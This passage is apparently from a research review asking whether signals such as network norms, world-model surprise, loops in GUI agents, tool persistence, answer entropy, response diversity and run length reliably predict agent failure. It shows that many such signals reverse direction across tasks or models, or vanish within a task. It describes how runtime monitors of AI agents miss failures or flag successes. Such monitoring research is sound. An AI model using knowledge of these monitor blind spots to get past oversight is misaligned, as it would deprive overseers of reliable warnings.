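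Better agents had a lower maximum norm in all three tasks, despite the apparent sign reversal. Redman counts a falling norm as a gain in stability in the pole task and Lunar Lander but as a loss in Acrobot, presumably because it fell well below 1 there. A monitor that treated a high norm as the warning could have used the same rule in all three tasks, but one that used closeness to 1 would have had to change direction.

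Redman's other measure was the rank of the controllability matrix, which indicates how much of the system's motion the actions can influence. It was also consistent across tasks, with higher values in the better agents in all three. Both results come from comparing algorithms and stages of training, so they don't show whether either measure separates good and bad runs of the same agent.

### Specialized units in the controller

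Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020), in *How Do You Act?*, found a clearer reversal in a statistic that measures uniformity across the units of an agent's network rather than steadiness over time. They trained an agent on each of three tasks, switched off different groups of units and recorded how the damage changed the return. For each damaged copy, they computed the correlation between every remaining unit's activity and the agent's action. The variance of these correlations is high when some units are closely tied to a particular movement and others are not.

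Damaged copies with low variance earned the highest returns in both tasks with a pole on a cart. In the third task, swinging up a pendulum with no cart, copies with high variance did best. Meyes and colleagues suggest that controlling a cart requires many units to share the work, while swinging up a pendulum requires specialized ones. Differences in task difficulty can't explain the reversal, because copies were compared only with others on the same task. But they trained only one agent per task, so whether low or high variance goes with better performance might depend on the agent as well as the task.

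The results also limit the usefulness of a monitor that measures distance from normal. Such a monitor would have worked fairly well when the agent had to swing up a pole on a cart. Copies with a variance close to the undamaged agent's mostly did well there, and failures occurred at both high and low variance. Switching off units 100 to 119 produced a low return with high variance, while switching off units 270 to 289 produced a low return with low variance. In the pendulum task, however, some damaged copies had both a higher variance and a higher return than the original, so the monitor would have flagged copies that performed better than the undamaged agent.

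### A confusion signal that reversed on one task

*Reading the Room* (Aadithiyan, 2026) reports another reversal, this time in a world model, a network that predicts what an agent will observe next. Aadithiyan trained a small version of one such model, DreamerV3, on three tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart (cartpole), reaching a target with an arm (reacher) and swinging up a pendulum.

The study uses two measures of error. Surprise is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between what the model expected and what it inferred after seeing the observation. Reconstruction error is how badly the model reproduces the observation. Aadithiyan trained a probe on the model's hidden state to predict whether surprise was above its median. On cartpole, the probe's output closely followed a discounted count of recent surprises,

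C_t = Σ γⁱ 1[KL_{t−i} > median],

where the bracket equals 1 if surprise was above the median i steps ago and 0 otherwise, and γ is 0.95. Surprises at the current step and the two before it give a count of 2.85. The same three surprises ten steps later would contribute only 1.71. The count explained 80 percent of the variation in the probe's output, compared with 52 percent for current surprise alone. Aadithiyan calls this accumulated signal confusion.

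The main test is whether the probe detects anything beyond current surprise. Aadithiyan grouped states with similar levels of surprise into ten bins, then compared the 30 percent of states in each bin with the highest reconstruction error to the 30 percent with the lowest. The AUROC is the chance that a state with high reconstruction error gets a higher confusion score than a state with low error.

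| | Cartpole | Reacher | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.72 | 0.62 to 0.67 | 0.32 to 0.40 |
| Correlation of reconstruction error with the count, within bins | +0.39 | −0.09 | −0.12 |
| The same correlation over all states | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.33 |
| Variation in the probe's output that the count explains | 80% | 26% | 86% |

Aadithiyan says the sign of the within-bin correlation predicts whether the AUROC will be above or below 0.5, and recommends checking the sign before using the test on a new task. The reasoning is plausible. If states with high reconstruction error have had fewer recent surprises than others in their bin, a probe that counts surprises should give them lower scores.

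Reacher contradicts this rule. Its correlation is negative, so its AUROC should be below 0.5, but it was above 0.5 in all four training runs. The appendix nevertheless repeats the claim and lists reacher's correlation of −0.09 and AUROC of 0.62 as a match. The rule holds for two of the three tasks, and coin flips would do at least that well half the time. The count explains only 26 percent of the probe's output on reacher, so the probe is probably detecting something else there. If so, the count's correlation would do little to explain the result.

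The size of the pendulum reversal is also uncertain. The main results give an AUROC range of 0.32 to 0.40 across four training runs, but the appendix lists the values as 0.322, 0.371, 0.395 and 0.496, the last of which is indistinguishable from guessing. Their average is 0.396, and a t-test comparing them with 0.5 gives a p-value of about 0.07. When Aadithiyan relabeled the pendulum states by the count instead of reconstruction error, the AUROC rose only to 0.53, because current surprise already accounts for most of the count on that task.

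The paper's results contradict a further claim of opposite directions. According to the abstract, disagreement among several separately trained models, a common measure of uncertainty, scored below chance on the cartpole test where the probe scored 0.72. But the results list an AUROC of 0.550 for disagreement, slightly above chance.

Aadithiyan also used the probe to decide when an agent should check a real observation instead of relying on the model's predictions. High confusion triggered a check, on at most 30 percent of steps. These checks caught 68 percent of the most surprising steps on cartpole, 51 percent on reacher and 78 percent on pendulum, while checking at random would catch about 30 percent. For this purpose, high confusion was the right warning in all three tasks, and reversing the signal on pendulum because of the AUROC would have made the checks worse. The probe was still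 unnecessary on pendulum, since a threshold on the previous step's surprise caught 81 percent.

Aadithiyan removed the signal from the hidden state to test whether the model uses it. Removing it changed the probe's score, even ten steps later, and the decisions based on that score. It did not measurably change the accuracy of the model's next prediction or how far its imagined sequences drifted from reality. The model carries the signal forward, but there is little evidence that its predictions depend on it.

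None of these tests measures whether an agent succeeded at its task. Aadithiyan collected the states by taking random actions, and the outcomes were errors in the model's predictions. The pendulum result therefore suggests that a signal's direction can depend on which error it is used to predict, but it isn't evidence of a reversal between successful and failed runs.

### Detours and loops in successful runs

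Agents that operate software can be unstable in a more visible way, by taking detours and repeating themselves. In *How GUI Agents Fail*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026; not the team that studied anomaly detectors) built GraceBench, a benchmark of 169 tasks in ten mobile apps, to measure this. For each app, they mapped the screens and the actions that lead from one to another, then marked the routes that make progress on each task. A deviation is a step that leaves those routes, and a loop is a repeated sequence that makes no progress.

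Eleven models, tested with both detailed and concise instructions, produced a total of 3,718 runs. Of the 1,294 successful runs, 663 (51 percent) contained a deviation or a loop. An alarm triggered by either would therefore have gone off in about half of the successful runs.

The direction was still the expected one, because failed runs were much less stable.

| Instructions | Steps off the route, successes | Steps off the route, failures | Runs with a loop, successes | Runs with a loop, failures |
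|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 9% | 31% | 21% | 65% |
| Concise | 14% | 36% | 27% | 65% |

An alarm that flags any loop would have an AUROC of 0.72 with detailed instructions and 0.69 with concise ones. It would miss about a third of the failures. Part of its success comes from the benchmark allowing an agent only 15 actions, since every loop uses up some of them. The figures also combine strong and weak models and easy and hard tasks.

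To compare what happens after a deviation more fairly, Zhang and colleagues matched runs of the same task that had left the route at a similar stage and after similar progress. Agents that returned within three actions succeeded in 26 percent of runs, compared with 13 percent for those that did not. A detour is thus a weaker sign of failure if the agent quickly corrects it.

Recovery is a less dependable sign of success when comparing models. Zhang and colleagues' recovery score gives full credit for returning to the route in one step, half credit for two steps, and none for never returning. With detailed instructions, successful runs averaged 0.73 and failed runs 0.57. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the highest success rate, had the lowest recovery score under both kinds of instructions, probably because it seldom left the route and its few deviations may have occurred at the hardest points.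 Across all eleven models, the rank correlation between success and recovery was −0.45 with detailed instructions and −0.11 with concise ones, but neither is distinguishable from zero with so few models.

### When the working tools change

Persistence becomes a failure when the circumstances that justified it change. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) adapts a psychological test in which people sort cards by a rule that changes without warning. The agent has three groups of tools that do the same job under different names. Only one group works at a time, and the others return a failure message.

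In Ye's test, tool group A works for the first 15 turns and group B for the next 25. Ye then copies the session into three branches. B keeps working in the first, A works again in the second, and group C works for the first time in the third. The branches share the same history and differ only in which tools now work. The table gives the percentage of turns after the branching point on which the agent completed the task. The last row covers all periods that follow a change and gives the percentage of them in which the agent called the same set of groups on every turn.

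| | mimo-v2.5 | deepseek-v4-pro | gemini-3.5-flash-lite | gpt-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B keeps working | 100 | 94 | 80 | 98 |
| A works again | 99 | 75 | 74 | 100 |
| C works for the first time | 60 | 66 | 39 | 87 |
| Fixed routine | 66 | 50 | 66 | 9 |

Sticking with B is right in the first branch and wrong in the other two, so the agent's steadiness alone doesn't show which branch it is in. After A started working again, gemini-3.5-flash-lite often settled into calling only A, which was right. But after C became the working group, the model often settled into a routine that left C out.

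The most varied agent, gpt-5.5, completed the most tasks after the switch to C because it usually called the working group along with others. But it had one of the lowest scores on another of Ye's measures, which multiplies together the share of calls that went to the working group in each period. The extra calls made completion more likely but used more resources.

Ye then told the agents to reuse the tool that had most recently worked and to switch groups after a failure. With this instruction, gpt-5.5's average score for focusing on the working group rose from 0.14 to 0.86, and deepseek-v4-pro's rose from 0.38 to 0.74, but the other two models barely improved. Under this instruction, whether an agent should persist or switch depends on the last result. A monitor could likewise count only repeated calls to tools that have just failed. That would avoid penalizing useful persistence, but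 it would still raise false alarms on an agent like gpt-5.5, which kept calling failing tools alongside working ones. It also requires tools that report their failures.

### Why Sentinel uses two detectors

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024) presents Sentinel, a robot monitor with separate detectors for erratic behavior and lack of progress. It is designed for policies that generate short sequences of actions, called chunks. The first detector flags erratic behavior by measuring how consistent these chunks are over time. The second uses a vision-language model to answer questions about a video of the robot and detect when the policy "confidently and consistently" takes actions that don't solve the task.

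A consistency detector can't catch both erratic failures and consistent ones, because a robot that keeps reaching for the wrong place may be just as consistent as one that succeeds. Reversing the detector to flag consistent behavior would make it flag successful runs and miss erratic failures. Suppose half of all failures are less consistent than any success, and the other half are exactly as consistent as the successes. The detector's AUROC is then 0.75, because it ranks the erratic failures perfectly and the others no better than chance. Measuring how far a run's consistency is from normal doesn't help with the others either, since their consistency is normal.

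Sentinel requires only a set of successful runs and a description of the task. The successful runs show how much inconsistency is normal, as in the third view of direction, and the description gives the video model the robot's goal. Together, the two detectors caught 18 percent more failures than either did alone. Using both can also add false alarms. If each detector independently flagged 5 percent of successful runs, an alarm triggered by either would flag almost 10 percent of them.

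*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) explains that a monitor should catch erratic failures quickly, whereas a lack of progress does not require immediate intervention. The consistency check is suited to catching erratic failures because it takes very little computation. Checking progress can take longer. Unlike consistency, progress is a good sign in every task, but the monitor can measure it only if someone has specified the goal.

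## Whether falling entropy means a language model is getting closer to the truth

The entropy of a language model's eventual answer measures how far the model has settled on an answer, and the model can settle on a wrong one. As the model reasons through a problem in writing, the range of answers it might give often narrows, so the entropy falls. Using this fall as a measure of progress requires no description of the goal, and researchers already use it to decide when a model can stop reasoning and to predict whether it will be right.

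### Becoming certain and becoming correct

Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026), in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, separate certainty from correctness with two measures. Suppose we interrupt the model after step k of its reasoning and let it finish many times. Its final answers form a probability distribution with entropy H_k, in which the right answer has probability p_k. The two measures are

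δ_k = H_{k−1} − H_k and Δ_k = log₂(p_k / p_{k−1}).

The first is positive when the model has become more certain, and the second is positive when the right answer has become more likely. They can have opposite signs, as in this example with three possible answers:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer 1 | Wrong answer 2 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.57 bits |
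| After the step | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.99 bits |

Entropy fell by 0.58 bits, but the right answer's probability halved, so Δ_k is −1. The opposite happens when a model becomes less confident in a wrong answer. If the probabilities go from 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05 to 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20, entropy rises from 0.57 to 1.49 bits while the right answer becomes six times as likely.

The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption is that, among steps that reduce entropy, the right answer gains on average:

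E[Δ_k | δ_k > 0] ≥ ε_k > 0.

Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues prove that falling entropy alone doesn't mean a language model is getting closer to the truth. In their example, two answers start at 50 percent each, and the next token is equally likely to move the right one to 90 percent or to 10 percent. Entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.47 either way, but the log probability of the right answer falls by an average of 0.74 bits.

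The average of Δ_k over all the steps a model might take is at most zero. This is because the logarithm is concave and the model's probability for the right answer before a step is the average of its probabilities after each possible step, weighted by how likely each step is. The assumption can therefore hold only if Δ_k is negative on average among the steps that don't reduce entropy.

Entropy falls when a model becomes more confident in the answer it already favors, whether or not that answer is right. Suppose there are two possible answers and the right one has a probability of 0.7, which the next step will move to either 0.9 or 0.5. Entropy falls only if it moves to 0.9, so falling entropy is a good sign. If the right answer starts at 0.3 and moves to either 0.5 or 0.1, entropy falls only if it moves to 0.1, so falling entropy is a bad sign. A monitor would have to interpret falling entropy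 in opposite ways for questions the model tends to get right and questions it tends to get wrong.

### Sixteen models on four benchmarks

Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues tested how entropy and the right answer's probability, p_k, move together in 16 open models. Each model reasoned through each question once. From regular checkpoints in that reasoning, the researchers had the model finish the problem 16 times and used the answers to estimate both quantities. They correlated entropy with −log p_k across the checkpoints. A positive correlation means entropy fell as the right answer became more likely. Each correlation comes from one attempt at one question, so differences in difficulty between questions can't produce it.

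The table gives average correlations for eight of the models. GSM8K has grade-school math problems, SVAMP has arithmetic word problems, ARC has multiple-choice science questions, and MATH has competition problems, here limited to algebra.

| Model | GSM8K | SVAMP | ARC | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, base | −0.297 | +0.302 | −0.097 | −0.617 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | +0.641 | +0.466 | +0.793 | +0.509 |
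| Llama-3.1-8B, base | −0.315 | +0.335 | −0.028 | −0.393 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | +0.755 | +0.766 | +0.712 | +0.487 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, base | +0.783 | +0.663 | +0.698 | +0.288 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instruction-tuned | +0.867 | +0.933 | +0.849 | +0.726 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | +0.499 | +0.802 | +0.701 | −0.541 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled | +0.795 | +0.593 | +0.783 | −0.775 |

The study includes six models before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of following instructions. Tuning raised the correlation in 23 of 24 comparisons. On GSM8K, a monitor that treated falling entropy as progress would have been misleading for the base version of Gemma-2-9B but correct for the tuned version. For the distilled DeepSeek-R1, a small model trained for reasoning, the correlation reverses between two sets of math problems.

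Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues attribute these results to the model's training and ability. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, whether or not the reasoning in it is correct. They prove that if a model matches its training data closely enough, its reasoning will be informative about the answer that follows, but that answer need not be right. Training on worked solutions that end in the right answer, or rewarding right answers, ties certainty to correctness. On problems beyond the model's ability, its reasoning may contain too little information about the right answer for this to work.

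The best evidence for the role of training is an experiment with Gemma-2-2B. The researchers fine-tuned the base model on worked GSM8K solutions and measured the correlation during training. It began negative, then became positive and stayed so. In four other tests, they shuffled the words of the reasoning, and correlations between 0.52 and 0.80 fell to between −0.13 and 0.02. The correlation therefore depends on the reasoning's word order, not just its length.

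Their explanation doesn't fit every result. The two base Qwen models had correlations of 0.68 and 0.78 on GSM8K without tuning. Difficulty alone also doesn't explain well why DeepSeek-R1 had a correlation of −0.775 on MATH, because the tuned Gemma-2-9B, which is not a reasoning specialist, had a correlation of +0.509 on the same problems.

The length limit may have contributed. The researchers stopped each continuation after 600 tokens and counted all outputs without a readable answer as the same "null" answer. A model that reasons at length could often reach the limit on hard problems before giving an answer. If all 16 continuations did, the entropy and the right answer's probability would both be zero. If eight reached the right answer and the other eight hit the limit, the entropy would be 1 bit and the probability 0.5. Entropy would then rise as the right answer became more likely, which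 makes the correlation negative. Null answers could also exaggerate the benefit of tuning, since fine-tuning on GSM8K taught the model the answer format as well as the reasoning.

Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the assumption itself, because estimating the average gain at every step would take too much computation. Their correlation also includes steps where entropy rises, which the assumption does not cover. They do not derive the assumption from any training method.

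### Lowering entropy and preventing its collapse

A related dispute is about entropy during training. Many reasoning models learn by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers and training makes successful attempts more likely. Researchers usually measure the average entropy of the next token, not the entropy of the final answer. It tends to fall steeply, sometimes almost to zero, which they call entropy collapse.

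Some researchers lower entropy on purpose. According to *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025), Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues first studied this for language models after pretraining, in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (2025). *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports that minimizing entropy, without giving the models correct answers, improved scores on four sets of math problems and one set of science questions. The largest gains came from models that had scored near zero because they struggled to follow instructions, so part of the improvement may come from following instructions better rather than reasoning better.

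Lowering entropy can raise accuracy by making a model give the answers it already favors more often. Suppose a model gets six questions right 60 percent of the time and four others right 30 percent of the time, and whenever it misses a given question, it gives the same wrong answer. Its average accuracy is 48 percent. If training made it always give its favored answer, it would get the first six right every time and always miss the other four, so its accuracy would rise to 60 percent without any new knowledge.

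Other researchers see entropy collapse as an obstacle, because a model that has stopped trying alternatives can't discover better ones. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, analyze how the collapse happens. For one type of training update, the change in entropy is approximately

−η × Cov(log π, A),

where η is the learning rate, π is a token's probability and A is its advantage, a measure of how much better that attempt did than others at the same problem. When likely tokens tend to have high advantages, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. Cui and colleagues therefore restrict updates on the tokens with the highest covariance.

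Jin, Gao and colleagues tested this formula in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) and found that the covariance only weakly tracked the actual changes in entropy. They suspect this is because the theory assumes a simpler optimizer than the one used in practice.

Their training results also suggest that a model can improve whether or not its entropy falls. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 math problems. With ordinary training, entropy ended at 0.018 and average accuracy on five math benchmarks rose from 20.4 to 45.0 percent. With a method that kept entropy near its starting value, entropy ended at 0.31 and average accuracy was almost the same, at 45.4 percent.

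Attempts to encourage exploration don't always raise entropy. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) found that entropy is high at words that connect steps of reasoning, such as "because" and "however", and when a model checks its work. It therefore proposes a bonus for high-entropy tokens. When Jin and colleagues tried this method, entropy ended at 0.017, slightly lower than with ordinary training, and accuracy ended at 45.5 percent, slightly higher.

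The evidence for preserving entropy is better for a visual agent that can zoom in on parts of an image. *Diversity Over Frequency* (Kim, Tan and Kim, 2026) found that the agent's attempts became more repetitive both under ordinary training and when it was rewarded for zooming in. Adding a term that kept entropy up gave the highest accuracy on questions about spatial relationships. The best level of entropy may also change over time. For agents in changing environments, *Tracking Drift* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) derives a weight on entropy that grows with the square root of the environment's rate of change.

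Training can also make a model's confidence less useful for spotting wrong responses. Jin and colleagues found that training raised the probability the model gave to both right and wrong responses and narrowed the gap between them, more so when entropy collapsed further. This is compatible with the benefit of training that Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues found, because they followed the entropy of the final answer within one attempt, while Jin and colleagues compared average token probabilities between attempts.

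### Average accuracy and success in any of 64 tries

Lowering entropy can improve one measure of success and harm another. Jin and colleagues sampled 64 responses per question and recorded both the average accuracy and the share of questions answered correctly at least once. In the ten-question example, training that removed the model's uncertainty would raise its average accuracy from 48 to 60 percent, but the share answered correctly at least once in 64 tries would fall from about 100 percent to 60 percent.

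Scores on IF-Eval, a test of following instructions, show this trade-off. Jin and colleagues list 29 trained versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and six of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Compared with the model it started from, each of the 35 had a higher average score but was less likely to succeed at least once in 64 tries.

However, the trade-off doesn't explain the differences among the trained versions. The table gives rank correlations between their entropy and their IF-Eval scores.

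| Trained versions of | Average over 64 tries | Success in any of 64 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (6) | −0.83 | +0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (29) | +0.63 | −0.32 |

In the Llama models, lower entropy went with a higher average and fewer questions solved at least once, as in the example. In the Qwen models, lower entropy went with a lower average and more questions solved at least once. Jin and colleagues also report Pearson correlations for Qwen, which show the same pattern (+0.67 and −0.62).

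The Llama figures are weak evidence because they come from only six models. The rank correlation for average accuracy is −0.83. Six unrelated pairs of values would produce a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, about 6 percent of the time, and this is one of 14 correlations that Jin and colleagues report for Llama. The +0.46 correlation falls to 0.05 without one version, which was trained only on attempts that did no better than average. That version's entropy was 2.18, while none of the others exceeded 0.20.

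The Qwen figures cover more models, but eleven of them differ only in their training problems, so they are not independent. On coding problems, by contrast, lower entropy correlated with better scores for both Qwen and Llama on both measures. All these correlations compare trained models, so they are more relevant to choosing between models than to flagging a bad run.

### When there are many good answers

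A model that settles on one answer to a math problem has succeeded if that answer is right. A request for a metaphor or slogan has many good answers, so a model that always gives the same one may be failing its users even if each response is fine.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, sampled 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They converted each response to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then compared embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. In 79 percent of cases, a model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Average similarities between different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

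Whether a similarity of 0.8 indicates too little variety depends on the baseline. Responses to unrelated requests had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues give this range only as a reference for the scale. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, propose a stricter comparison with pairs of responses that answer the same request with different ideas, such as one that compares time to a river and another that compares it to a thief. The median similarity of such pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of them exceeded 0.8. In the original study, 61 percent of same-request pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Answering the same request therefore explains much of the similarity, but not all of it.

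Schaeffer and colleagues also used a language model to label what each response compared time to. In data from 43 of the original study's models, 90 percent of the responses mentioned a river, so two responses picked at random would both mention one about 81 percent of the time. In 15 other models, the figure was 80.5 percent. The comparisons in this second group had the same entropy as about six equally common ones, but some responses listed several metaphors, and without those responses the number fell to 1.9. A monitor based on this entropy would have counted a single response with a long list as variety.

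A monitor that looks at one response at a time can't detect this kind of failure, because a river is a good metaphor for time. High variety isn't always a success either, since random text is varied too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried rewording the request, for instance by telling the model it was a poet who avoids clichés. The two strongest rewordings cut the most common idea from 48 percent of the classifiable responses to about 35 percent. But the share of responses that the labeling model couldn't classify rose from 20 to around 40 percent, and the researchers did not measure quality.

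Neither study compares the models with people. Writers have likened time to a river since Heraclitus, so a model that usually does the same might reflect human habits. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human responses online but suspected that language models had written most of them. Without a reliable human sample, a monitor that measures distance from normal has no baseline for how much people's responses usually vary.

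## Whether reversals are real or come from mixing easy and hard tasks

Much of the evidence so far compares runs of different tasks, and some tasks are harder than others. A statistic can look like a sign of failure just because it is higher on hard tasks. Pooling easy and hard tasks can also reverse a relationship, which is known as Simpson's paradox. Many apparent signals and reversals might therefore come from the mix of tasks.

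Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at an easy task and 100 at a hard one. The table shows how many of its short and long runs succeed.

| | Short runs | Long runs |
|---|---|---|
| Easy task | 72 of 90 (80%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| Hard task | 1 of 10 (10%) | 18 of 90 (20%) |
| Both tasks | 73 of 100 (73%) | 27 of 100 (27%) |

Long runs do better on each task, but they do much worse overall because most of them are attempts at the hard task. An alarm that flags long runs has an AUROC of 0.73 on the pooled data and 0.47 on each task separately. Flagging long runs is still useful if an engineer doesn't know which task each run belongs to, since checking them will find 73 of the 100 failures. But it is the wrong way to choose which attempts at a given task to stop.

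Pooled and within-task AUROC are linked by a formula, because every pair of a failure and a success comes either from one task or from two:

A_pooled = w × A_within + (1 − w) × A_cross,

where w is the share of pairs that come from the same task. In the example, w is 0.31 and the cross-task AUROC is 0.85, which gives 0.31 × 0.47 + 0.69 × 0.85 = 0.73. With hundreds of tasks, w is tiny. When Shi and Assunção pooled runs of seven models on 500 software issues, only 0.34 percent of the pairs came from the same issue. A high pooled AUROC is then almost no evidence that a monitor can tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

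### Coding agents on the same problem

CoderForge-Preview is a public collection of 413,278 coding-agent runs, with repeated attempts at many problems. The main same-problem analysis used 77,169 of these runs. When a failed run was paired at random with a successful one, the failed run had more shell commands 70 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent when both runs were from the same problem.

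The analysis tested more than 30 possible signals, and only six held up both overall and within problems. The table shows four of these six, followed by some that failed. Each percentage is the share of same-problem pairs that fitted the expected direction, excluding pairs in which both runs behaved alike.

| Behavior | Expected to go with | Pairs that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Editing three or more files early | Failure | 63.7% |
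| Repeating an identical command early | Failure | 59.6% |
| More than five early commands that are not tests | Failure | 57.5% |
| Tests make up over 20% of early commands | Success | 56.7% |
| Four or more shell commands in a row | Failure | 53.5% |
| A long stretch of thinking at the start | Failure | 51.0% |
| Viewing a file before editing it | Success | 48.2% |
| Testing between edits | Success | 44.9% |
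| Making the first edit quickly | Success | 42.8% |

The last three results were the opposite of what good practice among human programmers would suggest. The analysis gives no pooled figures for them, so they may not be examples of Simpson's paradox. The result on testing between edits may have occurred because a failing agent goes through more rounds of editing and testing, which gives the pattern more chances to occur.

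Even the signals that held up are weak. There were at least 12,286 same-problem pairs, and the two runs differed on the three-file measure in only 2,428 of them. If we count the other pairs as ties, that measure's AUROC is at most 0.53, and none of the four signals exceeds 0.57. "Early" means the first 30 percent of a run, which a monitor can't identify until the run is over. A longer run has more time within that window to edit a third file or repeat a command, so these measures may partly reflect run length.

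Whether failed runs are longer than successful ones depends on whether the comparison holds the agent or the task fixed. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) reports that failed runs were 12.6 to 82.5 percent longer, depending on the agent and benchmark. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) compared 19 agents on the same 500 tasks and found that every agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, by 14 to 112 percent. But when it compared different agents on the same task, the successful agents took more steps, averaging 44.0 against 39.6 for those that failed.

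Neither result shows whether a long run indicates success or failure for a given agent on a given task, because the first comparison mixes tasks and the second mixes agents. Stronger agents tended to read more code before editing and to spend more of their steps on testing, which may be why the successful runs were longer.

### Monitors that recognize hard tasks

Researchers need repeated attempts by the same agent at the same task to hold both fixed. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) uses several collections of such attempts, including one of 80,036 attempts at coding tasks by three Llama models. The table compares a predictor trained on the agent's behavior with a scorer that uses only how often that model fails that task.

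| Information used | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| First 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| The task's failure rate only | 0.945 | 0.500 |

The scorer's within-task AUROC is exactly 0.5 because every attempt at a task gets the same score. The behavioral predictor picks up some information about the run, but slowly. Among runs that lasted at least ten turns, its within-task AUROC rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten, so the improvement isn't just due to short runs dropping out.

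Published monitors did no better early in a run. On 67,074 runs by a stronger model, the monitor EarlyEval had a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72 before the agent had done anything. Within tasks, it scored 0.500 at that point, between 0.45 and 0.52 over the first five steps, and below 0.58 even at the end of the run. A reconstruction of another monitor, Automata, scored 0.507 within tasks after one turn. Probes trained on the activations of two models averaged about 0.51.

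*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) reports the same gap in mathematical reasoning. A probe that used a model's activations after only four tokens had a pooled AUROC of 0.849 for predicting a correct answer, close to a published result. On 22 problems with enough right and wrong attempts, its within-problem AUROC was 0.496, about chance. Some early information existed, but it was concentrated in three problems the model rarely failed. In two of these, the failed attempts were a sixth to a quarter as long as the successful ones, apparently because the model answered without reasoning.

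Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues then asked how accurate a monitor must be for stopping runs early to increase the number of tasks solved. They replayed recorded runs under a fixed token budget, with simulated monitors that could stop a run after five turns. On one collection of runs, stopping early began to help at a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, and about 0.93 with 5 million. The early monitors they tested scored between 0.50 and 0.55. On another collection, even a perfect monitor did not increase the number of tasks solved at budgets from 2 to 10 million tokens. A monitor must be accurate because stopping a run that would have succeeded loses a solved task, while stopping a failing run saves only its remaining tokens.

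Information about difficulty was much more useful for choosing which tasks to attempt. With 2 million tokens, a policy that chose tasks by another model's success rates solved 162 tasks, compared with 53 for one that took the tasks in turn. Both the replay and the policy relied on knowing the average number of tokens each task used, so the advantage could be smaller in practice.

Failures were also harder to predict in stronger models. Among 17 models, the weakest had a within-task AUROC of 0.832, while the two strongest had 0.444 and 0.490. The 0.444 is not good evidence of a reversal, because each model had only about 30 tasks with both outcomes, so chance alone would typically move the AUROC by about 0.075.

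### Apparent reversals from mixing models

Comparing different models on the same task can also create an apparent reversal. Shi and Assunção trained predictors on the text of agents' runs, without naming the model. The predictors had an AUROC of about 0.60 when comparing different models' attempts at the same issue, while knowing only which model made each attempt gave 0.72.

They then split the pairs by which model had failed. The AUROC was 0.68 to 0.69 when the weaker model had failed and the stronger one had succeeded, but 0.42 when the stronger model had failed. The predictors had partly learned to recognize the weaker models, which leads to wrong rankings when a weaker model does better. The reversal does not come from a statistic that changes its meaning.

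### Which reversals remain

The objection does not apply to two of the results, because neither comes from pooling tasks. One is the reversal of episode length between the pole and car tasks. The other is the sign change between control tasks in the experiments that switched off parts of an agent's network.

The best evidence that the sign can change with the model alone comes from Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*. They sampled many responses from five models to each of 258 mathematics and science questions and averaged token entropy over each response. The table gives the chance that a correct response has lower entropy than an incorrect one.

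| Model | Same question | Different questions | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4-E4B | 0.622 | 0.836 | 0.833 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.513 | 0.640 | 0.639 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.509 | 0.739 | 0.737 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.482 | 0.739 | 0.736 |
| Gemma 4-26B | 0.422 | 0.590 | 0.588 |

In the pooled data, high entropy is a sign of failure for all five models. In comparisons within the same question, it is a sign of failure for Gemma 4-E4B but a weak sign of success for Gemma 4-26B. Pooling hid this reversal rather than creating it, so the objection about mixing tasks can also count against the view that uncertainty is a sign of failure everywhere.

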